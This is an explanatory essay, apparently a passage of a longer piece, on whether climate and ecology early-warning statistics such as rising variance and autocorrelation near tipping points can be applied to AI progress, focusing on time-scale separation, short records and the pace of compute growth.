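# Time-scale separation and short time series when applying early-warning statistics to AI progress

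## How early-warning statistics work and why they were proposed for AI

Early-warning statistics are measures, chiefly variance and lag-1 autocorrelation, that may rise before a system abruptly changes state. Variance measures how widely the system fluctuates, and lag-1 autocorrelation measures how closely each observation resembles the one before it. Climate scientists compute both for ocean currents and ice sheets, and ecologists compute them for lakes and fisheries, partly because neither requires a detailed model of the system.

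Several writers have described the risks of AI in the same vocabulary of thresholds, feedback loops and tipping points, which suggests that the same statistics might give warning of an abrupt change in AI capabilities or in AI's effects on society. But the statistics work only if the pressure on a system changes slowly compared with the time the system takes to recover from a disturbance. They also require a long record of regular observations, whereas AI progress is fast and its records are short.

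### A ball in a bowl

As a stable state loses its stability, a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances. Researchers call this critical slowing down. The system behaves like a ball in a bowl, pushed about by small random knocks. In a steep bowl, the ball rolls back quickly and stays near the bottom. As the bowl grows shallower, the same knocks push the ball farther and it takes longer to return. Someone who could see only the ball could still infer that the bowl was flattening, because the ball would wander more widely and each position would be more like the last. Once the bowl is flat, nothing holds the ball and it rolls away. Clarke et al. (2026) describe the symptoms of critical slowing down as fluctuations that get larger and last longer.

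Near a stable state μ, the position x of such a system approximately follows the equation

dx = −α(x − μ)dt + σdW.

The first term pulls x back towards μ. Its strength, α, is the return rate, at which small deviations decay. Without further noise, a deviation shrinks to 37% of its size in a time of 1/α, called the relaxation time. The second term adds random noise, where dW is the noise, independent from one moment to the next, and σ is its strength.

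Both indicators follow from this equation. The square of a deviation decays at rate 2α while noise adds variance at rate σ², and the two effects balance when the variance equals σ²/2α. On average, a fraction exp(−αΔ) of a deviation remains after a lag Δ, and the rest of the later deviation is new noise, so the correlation between observations separated by Δ is exp(−αΔ). As α falls towards zero, the variance grows without limit and the autocorrelation approaches 1.

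Suppose that α falls from 1 to 0.25 while σ stays the same. The variance rises fourfold, from 0.5σ² to 2σ², and the autocorrelation at Δ = 1 rises from 0.37 to 0.78. If α stays at 1 and σ doubles, the variance also quadruples, but the autocorrelation remains at 0.37. A rise in variance alone may therefore mean only that the random shocks to the system have become stronger. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) recommends checking that both indicators show similar trends for a similar reason, since a single event such as a once-in-a-century drought can raise the variance on its own.

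### Why the return rate falls

The return rate falls to zero at a bifurcation, a value of the forcing at which a stable state disappears or becomes unstable. Forcing here means the outside condition that changes over time and pushes the system, such as temperature. Most work on early warning concerns the saddle-node bifurcation, in which a stable state meets an unstable one and both vanish. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, start from its simplest form:

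dx = −(x² + λ)dt + σdW,

where λ is the forcing. While λ is negative, the system has a stable state at √|λ|, the bottom of the bowl, and an unstable one at −√|λ|, the rim. As λ rises towards zero, bottom and rim approach each other, and at zero they merge. Near the stable state the return rate is α = 2√|λ|.

The square root has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants early notice. Take a system that starts at λ = −0.25, where α is 1, and let the forcing move towards zero:

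| Share of the distance to the bifurcation covered | Return rate α | Variance, relative to the start | Autocorrelation at Δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 75% | 0.5 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 94% | 0.25 | 4 | 0.78 |
| 98% | 0.125 | 8 | 0.88 |

The variance has only doubled when the system has covered three quarters of the distance to the bifurcation, and the fourfold rise in the earlier example comes when it has covered 94%. These figures are somewhat idealised, because the formulas hold for small deviations and because, close to the bifurcation, a random disturbance can push the system out of its stable state before the return rate reaches zero.

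The same square-root relationship can be used to forecast when the bifurcation will occur. If λ changes at a constant rate, α² falls linearly, so a researcher can extend the line to zero to estimate the date. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and several ways it can fail. For instance, the forcing may change pace or reverse, or the system may be too far from the bifurcation for the square-root relationship to apply.

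Observers also seldom measure the critical variable by itself. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen analyse a measurement that mixes it with a second, stable variable. Both indicators still rise, but they can stay almost flat until the bifurcation is very near. If the stable variable initially accounts for 90% of the variance, quadrupling the critical variable's variance raises the total by only 30%. This seems likely to matter for AI, where any test score reflects many abilities.

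Experiments have supported the theory in cases where the experimenters had good reason to expect a bifurcation. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) reviews several of them. In laboratory yeast, variance and autocorrelation rose as researchers pushed the population towards collapse. Cultures of cyanobacteria recovered more slowly and showed rising autocorrelation as they neared collapse. A third team introduced a predator into a lake, kept a neighbouring lake as a control, and found the warning signs before the food web shifted.

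In these successful cases, researchers had controls or repeated runs and already understood the mechanism. Without those conditions, the indicators are more likely to miss a transition or to rise when none is coming. Boettiger and colleagues describe a model of a hunted population in which the variance falls before the collapse, and a grazing model in which both indicators rise although the population declines smoothly, with no bifurcation. So a researcher with no theory of how an unfamiliar system might tip cannot rely on rising indicators to signal a transition or on flat ones to rule it out.

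### The standard procedure

Researchers have to estimate α from a real record. They first remove the trend by fitting a smooth curve to the record and subtracting it, which leaves the deviations from a slowly moving stable state. A trend left in place would inflate both indicators, because observations on a slope lie far from their common average and close to their neighbours.

The researcher then computes the variance and the lag-1 autocorrelation of the deviations inside a rolling window, a stretch of the record of fixed length, and repeats this after moving the window forward by one observation, until it reaches the end of the record. A record of 200 observations and a window of 100 yield 101 values of each indicator. Du Plessis and colleagues advise a window long enough to capture the system's dynamics but short enough to leave a series of indicator values in which a trend could show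 up. The system's statistical properties should also stay roughly constant within each window. The lag-1 autocorrelation φ gives an estimate of the return rate, α = −ln φ/Δ, where Δ is now the interval between observations. For example, a φ of 0.78 at Δ = 1 gives back an α of about 0.25.

Finally, the researcher measures whether the indicator rises over time, usually with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation between −1 and 1. Tau is the number of pairs of indicator values in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. For the values 0.40, 0.45, 0.43, 0.52 and 0.60, nine of the ten pairs rise and one falls, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8.

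An indicator can drift upwards by chance, so a high tau alone is not a warning. Researchers therefore generate artificial series that resemble the record but contain no approaching bifurcation, and check how often these reach the same tau. A common method splits the record into waves of different frequencies and shifts them randomly relative to one another, which preserves the overall autocorrelation but removes any systematic change in it over time. Researchers still disagree about what counts as a fair comparison, and short records introduce further errors.

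### Three kinds of tipping

The literature sorts abrupt changes by cause, and not all of them involve a bifurcation. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the forcing crosses a bifurcation and the bowl under the ball disappears. In noise-induced tipping, a chance fluctuation throws the ball over the rim of a bowl that is still there. In rate-induced tipping, the forcing moves the bowl faster than the ball can follow, so the ball ends up outside even though the forcing has crossed no bifurcation.

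Critical slowing down is a symptom of an approaching bifurcation. But a large enough fluctuation can tip a system whose return rate has not changed, without any warning from the indicators. In rate-induced tipping, the outcome depends on how the forcing changes in future as well as on the present state, so even a perfect estimate of today's return rate would not be enough to predict whether the system will tip.

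### AI risk in the language of tipping points

In philosophy, Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the familiar picture of a sudden catastrophe caused by a superintelligent system with what she calls the accumulative hypothesis. On this hypothesis, many less severe disruptions from AI gradually wear down society's resilience, until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. Local harms compound until they reach a critical threshold, and feedback loops between the economy, politics and social life amplify them. In her scenario, set in 2035, manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, distrust, economic instability and rights violations have weakened institutions for years when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, unrest spreads, and governments are too weak to coordinate a response.

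This fits the ball and bowl quite well. The bowl grows shallower as resilience erodes, and the cyberattack is the knock. If the hypothesis is right, critical slowing down might appear as a society taking longer to recover from each successive crisis. Kasirzadeh does not draw this conclusion, but she lists early warning signals among the open questions in a footnote and recommends computer simulations as the next stage of work. She also considers the objection that nobody could track the cumulative effect of so many small disruptions, and replies that facing this complexity leads to better long-term strategies. That may be so, but she does not identify which quantity to measure.

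Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, uses the bowl to describe the AI system itself. The model comes from catastrophe theory, a branch of mathematics that classifies the ways stable states vanish. Its state x is some property of the system, such as its degree of misalignment, and a control parameter c determines whether a safe state exists. Perrier leaves open what the parameter is; it could be the compute or data used in training, or the intensity of attacks on the system's safeguards. Near the threshold, the landscape has the form V = x³ − cx (Perrier writes α instead of c, but α already means the return rate here).

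This formula has a valley only while c is positive, but Perrier's text places the safe state below the threshold, so the sign of c must be reversed to make them agree. The curvature at the bottom of the valley is 2√(3c), which shrinks with the square root of the distance to the threshold, as the return rate does in the saddle-node bifurcation. A slow approach to the threshold would therefore produce critical slowing down, but Perrier's model doesn't include one. Its parameter is random and may land on either side of the threshold, and the main result relates the probability of a crossing to the probability of very large losses. It is a toy model without data, and its practical advice is to find the parameter and keep it away from the threshold, not to monitor how the state fluctuates.

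Others use the vocabulary of thresholds and tipping points more loosely. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that a feedback loop of AIs building smarter AIs could produce threshold effects. In *Silicon Boundaries*, Thomä and Caldecott (2026) propose thresholds at which the contribution of AI and related technologies to social instability outweighs their benefits, and warn that crossing them may lead to irreversible tipping points. They name nine categories and more than thirty individual boundaries but have yet to define the thresholds. At the launch, Thomä added that the thresholds can move as safeguards and institutions change (Oxford Sustainable Finance Group, *AI could push society past points of no return, new research warns*, 2026). Moving thresholds are a further difficulty for early-warning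 statistics, because a forecast by extrapolation assumes that the bifurcation occurs at a fixed value of the forcing.

*Entropy Collapse* (2025) argues instead that the statistics would fail for AI in principle. It models systems that feed on their own output, such as generative models trained on text they produced. In this model, the diversity of output collapses in a single jump, while variance and autocorrelation time stay finite right up to the threshold and so give no warning. The paper ties critical slowing down too closely to continuous transitions. The state also jumps at a saddle-node bifurcation, yet the return rate still falls to zero beforehand. Even so, a system can have a threshold without slowing down on the way to it, and no one has established whether AI is such a system.

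### The series that exist, and a test nobody has run

These accounts differ on what the state and the forcing are. For Kasirzadeh, AI is the forcing and society is the state that may tip, so the relevant data would be on things like trust, market volatility and recovery from cyberattacks. For Perrier, the state belongs to the AI system itself. One could also treat the capability of the best models as the state and the compute used to train them as the forcing. This option at least has public records to draw on.

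Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a frontier release is the publication of a model at or near the best performance available. The research group Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On the website Globaia, which charts the index, the frontier rises from 122 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 at the latest update. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model, which has only been trained to predict text, predicts text it has not seen, so a lower loss is better.

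Nobody appears to have applied the standard procedure, which is to compute rolling variance or autocorrelation and test for a rise, to any of these frontier-capability series. Six searches of preprints and the wider web found no such study, though they could have missed one. The work they did find addresses other questions. *Critical slowing down for predicting controller induced loss of control in quadrotors* (2026) concerns drones in flight. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well different growth curves predict new data. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many discoveries an observer would have to see to tell an accelerating stream from a steady one.

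The nearest approach is an online essay, *Not Sigmoids, Not Exponentials*, in which Runchey suggests taking a formula that the physicist Didier Sornette developed for financial bubbles and fitting it to the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The formula contains a critical date and oscillations that speed up as the date approaches. Runchey does not carry out the fit, because the formula has seven parameters and METR's series is too short to estimate them reliably.

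It is also far from clear what stable state AI capability would return to. Early-warning statistics presuppose such a state. Du Plessis and colleagues set out the method's hypotheses, which they say are not always made explicit, and the first is that a stable equilibrium loses its stability as the system passes slowly through a bifurcation. Frontier capability climbs instead of hovering around a fixed level, and the best score to date can never fall. The closest equivalent would be a moving stable state, a path that training compute sets at each moment, with some releases landing above or below it and later ones returning to it. No one has shown that capability behaves like this. If it does, deviations from the path have a return rate and the formulas can apply, provided that capability returns to the path much faster than growing compute changes the path itself.

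## Time-scale separation: slow forcing, faster recovery, faster noise

That proviso is half of a condition known as time-scale separation: noise has to be much faster than recovery, and recovery much faster than forcing. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen write it as

τ_y ≪ τ_x ≪ τ_λ,

where ≪ means "much smaller than". τ_x is the relaxation time, 1/α. τ_y is the typical time over which the random influences on the system stay correlated with their own past. τ_λ is the forcing time, which is how long the forcing λ would take to reach its critical value λ_c at its present speed:

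τ_λ = (λ_c − λ)/(dλ/dt).

In a lake, for example, the wind might change within hours, the algae might take weeks to recover from a storm, and nutrients might build up over many decades. Someone who sampled the algae for two or three years could then treat the wind as random noise and the nutrient level as roughly fixed.

If τ_y ≪ τ_x, the knocks on the ball are independent, so any memory in its movements comes from the shape of the bowl. If τ_x ≪ τ_λ, the ball settles into the pattern of movement set by the bowl's present shape before that shape changes much. The variance and autocorrelation in a window then describe the system's present stability. Without this second separation, they describe a mixture of past states or a system still moving between states.

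Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen add another time scale, the average wait before noise-induced tipping, which shortens as the bifurcation approaches. If this wait becomes shorter than the window, the system is likely to tip before anyone can compute the indicators.

### Noise with a memory

Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen examine what happens when noise is not much faster than recovery by replacing the independent noise in the basic equation with noise whose autocorrelation decays at rate β. Both indicators still rise as α falls to zero, but their values now also depend on β.

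Suppose α stays at 1. If correlations in the noise decay ten times faster than the system recovers (β = 10), their formula gives an autocorrelation of 0.41 at Δ = 1, close to the 0.37 for independent noise. If they decay only as fast as the system recovers (β = 1), the autocorrelation is 0.74. A researcher who assumed independent noise would then estimate the return rate at 0.31, less than a third of its true value.

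If the noise gradually slows, the system could therefore appear to be losing stability. Lowering β from 10 to 1 also raises the system's variance 5.5-fold, even if the variance of the noise stays the same. Checking that variance and autocorrelation rise together helps avoid mistaking stronger shocks for a loss of stability, but it would not catch this error. One remedy that Du Plessis and colleagues describe is to model the noise as a process with its own memory and correct the estimate of α for it. This requires more data or some independent knowledge of the noise.

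### How close to the bifurcation the statistics hold

For the saddle-node bifurcation, one can work out where τ_x ≪ τ_λ breaks down. At a distance |λ| from the bifurcation, the relaxation time is 1/(2√|λ|). If the forcing moves at a constant speed r, the forcing time is |λ|/r. As |λ| shrinks, recovery takes longer while the time left gets shorter, so the separation erodes from both sides:

τ_λ/τ_x = 2|λ|^(3/2)/r.

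A system that starts at λ = −1 with r = 0.1 recovers in 0.5 time units and has 10 left before the bifurcation, a ratio of 20. When it has covered three quarters of the distance, the ratio has fallen to 2.5. Any system that approaches a saddle-node bifurcation at a constant speed will eventually violate the condition, and the amount of warning it gives before then is what matters.

A reasonable criterion is that the return rate should change by only a small fraction of itself during one relaxation time. Since α = 2√|λ|, it falls at a speed of r/√|λ|, and over a time of 1/α it loses a fraction r/(4|λ|^(3/2)). This fraction is small only if

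|λ| ≫ (r/4)^(2/3).

For r = 0.001 the right-hand side is about 0.004, and for r = 0.1 it is about 0.09. These are the distances at which α would change by 100% in one relaxation time, so the statistics become unreliable well before that. The table sets a stricter limit, a change of 10% per relaxation time, for systems that start at λ = −1:

| Forcing speed r | Time until the bifurcation | (r/4)^(2/3) | Share of the distance covered when α changes by 10% per relaxation time | Theoretical rise in variance by then |
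|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.004 | 98% | 7.4-fold |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.018 | 91% | 3.4-fold |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.09 | 60% | 1.6-fold |

Because of the square root, most of the rise in variance comes late in the approach, which is the part fast forcing makes unusable. With r = 0.001, a researcher could in principle see the variance rise sevenfold while the theory still holds. With r = 0.1, the theory holds only for a rise of about 60%, which would be hard to distinguish from chance variation.

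Rolling windows make the requirement even stricter, because each window must span many relaxation times yet be short compared with the forcing time. *Projection, Memory, and the Validity of Scalar Early-Warning Signals* (2026) notes that such windows become harder to find near the bifurcation because the relaxation time grows without limit. If a researcher wants each window to span 20 relaxation times, and the forcing to cover no more than a fifth of the remaining distance in that time, the forcing time must be at least 100 relaxation times. With r = 0.001, this condition holds until the system has covered 86% of the distance. With r = 0.1, the forcing time is only 20 relaxation times at the start, so no suitable window ever exists.

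### Lag, late tipping and drift

A system under fast forcing also lags behind its moving stable state. In the saddle-node model, the stable state √|λ| moves at a speed of r/(2√|λ|) and the system closes the gap at a rate of 2√|λ|, so the two balance at a lag of r/(4|λ|). *Tipping points near a delayed saddle node bifurcation with periodic forcing* (Zhu, Kuske and Erneux, 2014) derives the same lag from a more careful expansion, which fails once |λ| is of order r^(2/3), the scale of the limit above. At |λ| = (r/4)^(2/3), the lag equals √|λ|, which is half the distance between the stable and unstable states.

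The lag makes the system tip late. According to Zhu and colleagues, a system without noise jumps at about λ = 2.34r^(2/3), past the bifurcation at λ = 0. They cite experiments in several physical systems that confirmed this scaling. For r = 0.001, the overshoot is about 0.02. For r = 0.1, it is about 0.5, so a system that started at λ = −1 would reach the bifurcation after 10 time units but tip only after about 15. Noise can make the system jump earlier, sometimes before the bifurcation.

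A lagging system also looks more stable than it is. When λ reaches zero, the theory for very slow forcing predicts a return rate of zero. But Zhu and colleagues' solution implies that, with r = 0.1, small deviations still decay at a rate of about 0.68 at that moment, a third of the rate at the start. Even a perfect measurement of the return rate would therefore suggest some remaining safety at the point where the stable state disappears.

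Drift causes a different error by inflating the variance within a window. A steady drift of size D adds D²/12 to it. With r = 0.001 and a window of 100 time units centred on λ = −0.25, the stable state moves by about 0.1, which adds 0.0008. If σ is 0.05, the variance due to noise is 0.00125, so the drift inflates the variance by about two thirds. Faster forcing makes this worse. Researchers remove the trend to avoid this, but a filter can't distinguish slow drift from the slow fluctuations that grow near a bifurcation.

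Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, simulated these effects together in the same saddle-node model. He moved the forcing from −1 to 1 over 15 time units, a speed of about 0.13, and repeated the run 10,000 times. Variance and autocorrelation, computed across all the runs at each moment, rose steeply just before the jump, but long after the forcing had crossed the bifurcation. Real observers have only one run, so they must compute these statistics over a window of time. With a sliding window of 2 time units, the rise was much smaller, even though Lohmann subtracted the exact trend, which no observer would know. The rise was smaller still when he estimated the trend within each window.

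These results support a warning in *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (2026) that under rapid forcing the standard indicators either fail or respond too late to count as early. A late signal might still be of some use if people could reverse the forcing quickly, before the system had moved far.

### Four requirements and a way to test them

Even a system that meets the time-scale condition may not give a useful forecast. Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues (2025), in *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades*, list four requirements for predicting whether a system will tip within a given time, called the horizon:

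- The forcing is slow compared with the system's own dynamics.
- The noise is weak enough to be separable from those dynamics.
- The researcher can estimate the system's stability reliably and knows how uncertain the estimate is.
- The researcher knows how far ahead the trend in stability can be extrapolated.

People easily overlook the last of these. Ashwin and colleagues stress that a trend can fit the past very well over a long period and still not continue to a tipping point.

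To measure how much skill is possible, they simulated a system with two stable states whose lower state disappears when the forcing reaches 2. The forcing rose smoothly from 0 and levelled off at either 1 or 3, with equal probability, so that about half of the runs would tip. At a chosen prediction time, the method extrapolated the linear trend in α² to the end of the horizon and predicted tipping if the result fell below a threshold.

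A higher threshold catches more real transitions but also produces more false alarms. Ashwin and colleagues therefore tried the whole range and plotted the share of tipping runs correctly flagged against the share of other runs wrongly flagged, which gives a ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen tipping run gives a stronger warning than a randomly chosen non-tipping run. It is 1 for a perfect predictor and 0.5 for guessing. They ran 1,000 simulations and, for each combination of prediction time and horizon, compared the first 100 runs that tipped within the horizon with the first 100 that did not.

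The method predicted well when the threshold crossing was near and the horizon was short. Its skill fell quickly for earlier predictions and longer horizons, even though the forcing was slow, the noise was weak and the bifurcation was of the expected type. These conditions are close to ideal, so the method will probably do no better on real data.

In a second test, the forcing rose to a peak of either 1.5 or 2.5 and then fell back. Skill dropped substantially, and it could vanish for early predictions or long horizons. A system heading for a peak of 1.5 loses stability for a while, so the indicators correctly detect a trend. The prediction fails because the forcing later reverses, which could not have been predicted from the record of the system's state.

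### Accelerating cascades

The forcing on one system may depend on the state of another. Ashwin and colleagues study an accelerating cascade, in which a slowly changing forcing acts on a slow "upstream" system, which in turn forces a faster "downstream" one. If the upstream system tips, the forcing on the downstream system suddenly speeds up. In their simulations, the downstream system is 20 times faster than the upstream one, and both can tip.

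How much warning remains depends on the link between the upstream and downstream systems. When the downstream forcing was a constant plus a term proportional to the upstream state, the downstream system tipped after the upstream one. The method's predictions of downstream tipping were still better than random, though less accurate than those for the upstream system. Ashwin and colleagues then made the link active only while the upstream system was passing from one state to the other. The downstream system could then tip in the middle of the upstream transition, and predictions of downstream tipping were no better than random.

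Before the upstream system tips, the downstream forcing is almost constant, whether it will later reach a harmless peak or one that tips the downstream system. The downstream records are the same in both cases, so no statistic could tell them apart. Once the upstream transition begins, a warning is possible in principle, but only on the time scale of that transition, not that of the original slow forcing. Ashwin and colleagues give the melting of the Greenland ice sheet as a possible example. The meltwater flows into the North Atlantic, where it can destabilise the ocean circulation, and this flow would be greatest while the ice sheet was collapsing.

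The cascade shows a limit of the time-scale condition. The forcing time τ_λ depends on how fast the forcing is moving now. While the downstream forcing hardly moves, τ_λ is very long and the condition appears to hold easily, but τ_λ can collapse within moments when something upstream gives way. Time-scale separation today means that the statistics can describe today's stability, but it does not guarantee that the forcing will stay slow long enough for anyone to act on them.

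### Experiments with faster forcing

Pavithran and Sujith (2021), in *Effect of rate of change of parameter on early warning signals*, measured in the laboratory how faster forcing impairs early-warning signals. They used a Rijke tube, a metre-long duct with air flowing through it over an electrically heated wire mesh. At a heating power of about 600 watts, the steady, quiet state loses stability and the air begins to oscillate loudly, a transition called a Hopf bifurcation. They raised the voltage at constant rates between 5 and 240 millivolts per second and recorded the pressure 10,000 times a second.

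As the theory predicts, faster ramps delayed the onset of the oscillations. At 120 millivolts per second, the oscillations began about 470 watts beyond the bifurcation. The autocorrelation gave advance warning at every rate tested, whereas the variance rose sharply only at about the onset. But the warning time, measured from when the autocorrelation crossed 0.4, fell with the ramp rate r roughly as r^(−0.76), so a ramp ten times as fast left about a sixth of the time to respond.

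On the fast ramps, the experimenters had less time between the warning and the onset, even though the warning came at a power further below the onset. This larger gap was partly an effect of the delayed onset, and the voltage crossed it quickly. If the warning and the onset had always come at the same voltages, the warning time would have fallen inversely with the ramp rate, as r^(−1). Because the onset was delayed, the warning time fell more slowly than that.

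This is a favourable case for early warning. The air in the tube oscillates more than a hundred times a second while the voltage takes many seconds to rise, and measurements are extremely frequent. Under those conditions, raising the voltage faster shortened the warning but did not eliminate it.

The same problem arises if the forcing is ordinary but the system is slow. In *No warning for slow transitions*, Van der Bolt, van Nes and Scheffer (2021) simulated a harvested population as it approached collapse and varied how fast it responded. They kept 2,500 observations from before each transition so that all records were the same length. Variability and autocorrelation rose significantly in about 95% of runs at full response speed, but in about 40% at a fifth of that speed. Three other ecological models showed the same pattern.

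When they made the forcing eight times faster without changing the response speed, the share of significant trends fell from 100% to 60–68%, depending on the indicator. Part of the fall came from having fewer observations before the collapse, since they sampled at fixed intervals, but detection also got worse when they held the number of observations constant. So a longer or denser record can only partly compensate for poor time-scale separation.

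The paper's title is too strong, because a significant rise in 40% of runs is far more than the 2.5% the test would produce by chance. Still, most runs showed no significant rise, so we can infer little about a slow system from the absence of a trend. Van der Bolt and colleagues also see an advantage in slowness, because a system that has passed its threshold may respond so gradually that people can still reverse the forcing in time.

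These doubts also apply to the climate, where early-warning statistics have had some of their best-known uses. Lohmann judges that greenhouse gas emissions change conditions at least as fast as most parts of the Earth system can respond, except possibly the atmosphere. Ice sheets and the deep ocean probably respond too slowly to stay close to their moving stable states.

### The second COVID-19 wave

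The second wave of COVID-19 in Europe offered a test on real data, with a known threshold and daily records. An epidemic can grow when the reproduction number R_t, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1. While R_t is below 1, cases should settle at a low level maintained by imported infections. As R_t rises back towards 1, imported cases should start small outbreaks that last longer and longer, which is critical slowing down.

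*Overlapping timescales obscure early warning signals of the second COVID-19 wave* (Dablander, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2022) computed ten indicators for 27 European countries, from the lowest R_t after the first wave to the next peak in R_t. The theory predicts that nearly all of the indicators will rise. No more than three rose significantly in any country, none did in 11 countries, and variance and autocorrelation mostly fell.

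To find out why, they simulated an epidemic in a population of one million. The first wave began with an R_t of 3, which control measures cut to 0.5 within 25 days. R_t then stayed at 0.5 for 25 to 200 days before it climbed back to 1 at different speeds. After 200 days of low transmission, most indicators distinguished runs with an approaching second wave from runs without one. After 25 days of low transmission and a quick climb, the scenario closest to events in Europe, tests for a rising indicator almost never detected the approaching wave.

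Cases from the first wave were still falling when R_t began to rise again. The indicators are meant to detect a stable state losing its stability, but the system had never reached that state, so they mainly tracked the decline of the first wave. In the real data, the median time from lowest to highest R_t was only 42 days.

In the simulations, average case numbers fell whether or not a second wave was coming, but they fell less if it was. This difference made the two sets of runs easy to tell apart, so the indicator had a high AUC. A real epidemic gives only one run, and average case numbers fall in either case, so a test for a rise can be useless as an alarm despite the high AUC.

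Other researchers reached more favourable conclusions about the same pandemic. O'Brien and Clements (2021), in *Early warning signals predict emergence of COVID-19 waves*, found the signals more reliable before the second wave than before the first and third. This conflicts directly with Dablander and colleagues' findings, though the choice of starting date, indicator and rule for raising an alarm may explain some of the difference. Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, compared several countries and concluded that the signals can work if the forcing is slow and extreme shocks are rare, but may disappear when the forcing and the epidemic change on similar time scales. Dablander and colleagues advise against using the method when one outbreak follows closely on another, but they do not reject it for epidemics in general.

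## The time scales of AI development

Whether AI progress satisfies this condition depends on what counts as the system. Training compute is the natural candidate for the forcing, because it has grown fairly steadily. Recovery is harder to identify. It could mean a training run settling after a disturbance, which takes hours, or a legislature updating its rules, which takes years.

The noise also has both short-lived and lasting parts. Chance differences between repeated runs of the same test don't carry over to the next run, but a lucky discovery in training methods affects every later model that copies it. Reasoning models, which take time to think before they respond, arrived in September 2024, and their influence on later models has not faded, so their arrival can't be treated as fast noise.

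### How fast the forcing moves

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year. A quantity that grows g-fold each year doubles every 12 × ln 2/ln g months, so compute doubles every 5.2 months and cost every 6.6 months. Individual companies' spending rises at a similar pace. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

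Estimates of algorithmic efficiency are far less certain. Efficiency here means how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or data. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about threefold per year, but bases this on the falling price of running models, not on the compute needed to train them.

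| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Training cost | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 6 months |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency in training (Ho's best guess) | 10× | 3.6 months |
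| Algorithmic efficiency in running models | 3× | 7.6 months |

Researchers often multiply training compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". With Ho's best guess, effective compute grows fiftyfold a year and doubles every 2.1 months. The ends of his interval give doubling times of 3.6 and 1.5 months. This measure may mislead because some of the measured efficiency gains appear only at larger scale. Ho cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at one level of compute and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as much compute. A developer who stopped scaling up would therefore also miss some of the efficiency gains. Ho also notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, so compute alone may be the wrong forcing.

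The forcing time depends on the growth rate and the critical value, and nobody knows where the critical value lies or whether there is one. On a logarithmic scale, compute grows at a constant rate, so a threshold at ten times today's training compute is about 17 months away, and one at a hundred times is about 34 months away. A usable rolling window needs a forcing time of at least 100 relaxation times, so the system's relaxation time could be at most about five days for the nearer threshold and ten days for the farther one. If effective compute is the forcing, the limits are about two and four days.

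### How often anyone observes the frontier

Epoch AI publishes release dates and ECI scores for individual models. Its table includes 62 models that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released between January 2025 and 13 August 2026. Many are small, cheap versions, and companies often release several on the same day, so the number of useful observations depends on how strictly one defines the frontier:

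| Models counted | Release dates in 2025 | Release dates in 2026, to 13 August | Median gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models from the three companies | 27 | 18 | 12 days |
| Models within two ECI points of the best score to date | 11 | 7 | 30 days |
| Models that set a new best score | 7 | 4 | 48 days |

OpenAI set eight of the eleven records, Google two and Anthropic one. The gaps between records ranged from 16 to 61 days, so this short series is irregularly spaced.

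Releases have not slowed since. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, according to Mathrubhumi. Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October and a cheaper model on 18 November, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*. By 17 November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of two more models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

The gaps between record-setting releases also make recovery hard to detect. If the system recovers within five days, as the nearer threshold requires, the autocorrelation between observations 48 days apart is exp(−48/5), or less than 0.0001, so successive records would look unrelated. For the autocorrelation to reach even 0.37, the relaxation time would have to be 48 days, and the time-scale condition would then require a forcing time of at least 4,800 days, or 13 years. At the present growth rate, training compute would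 increase more than a billionfold in that time, so the forcing is too fast to meet the condition.

### Inside a training run

The fastest candidate is the training process, in which an algorithm called an optimizer adjusts the model's weights (its internal parameters) in many small steps. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats a language model as three coupled systems, each with its own measure of time: the layers through which the model processes an input, the steps of training, and the tokens (words or parts of words) the model generates.

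Generation doesn't change the weights, and a training step changes them only by an amount proportional to the learning rate η, which is small. Farid therefore treats the weights as the slow variable and the other two processes as fast dynamics that run to completion while the weights stay fixed. Early-warning statistics need this kind of time-scale separation.

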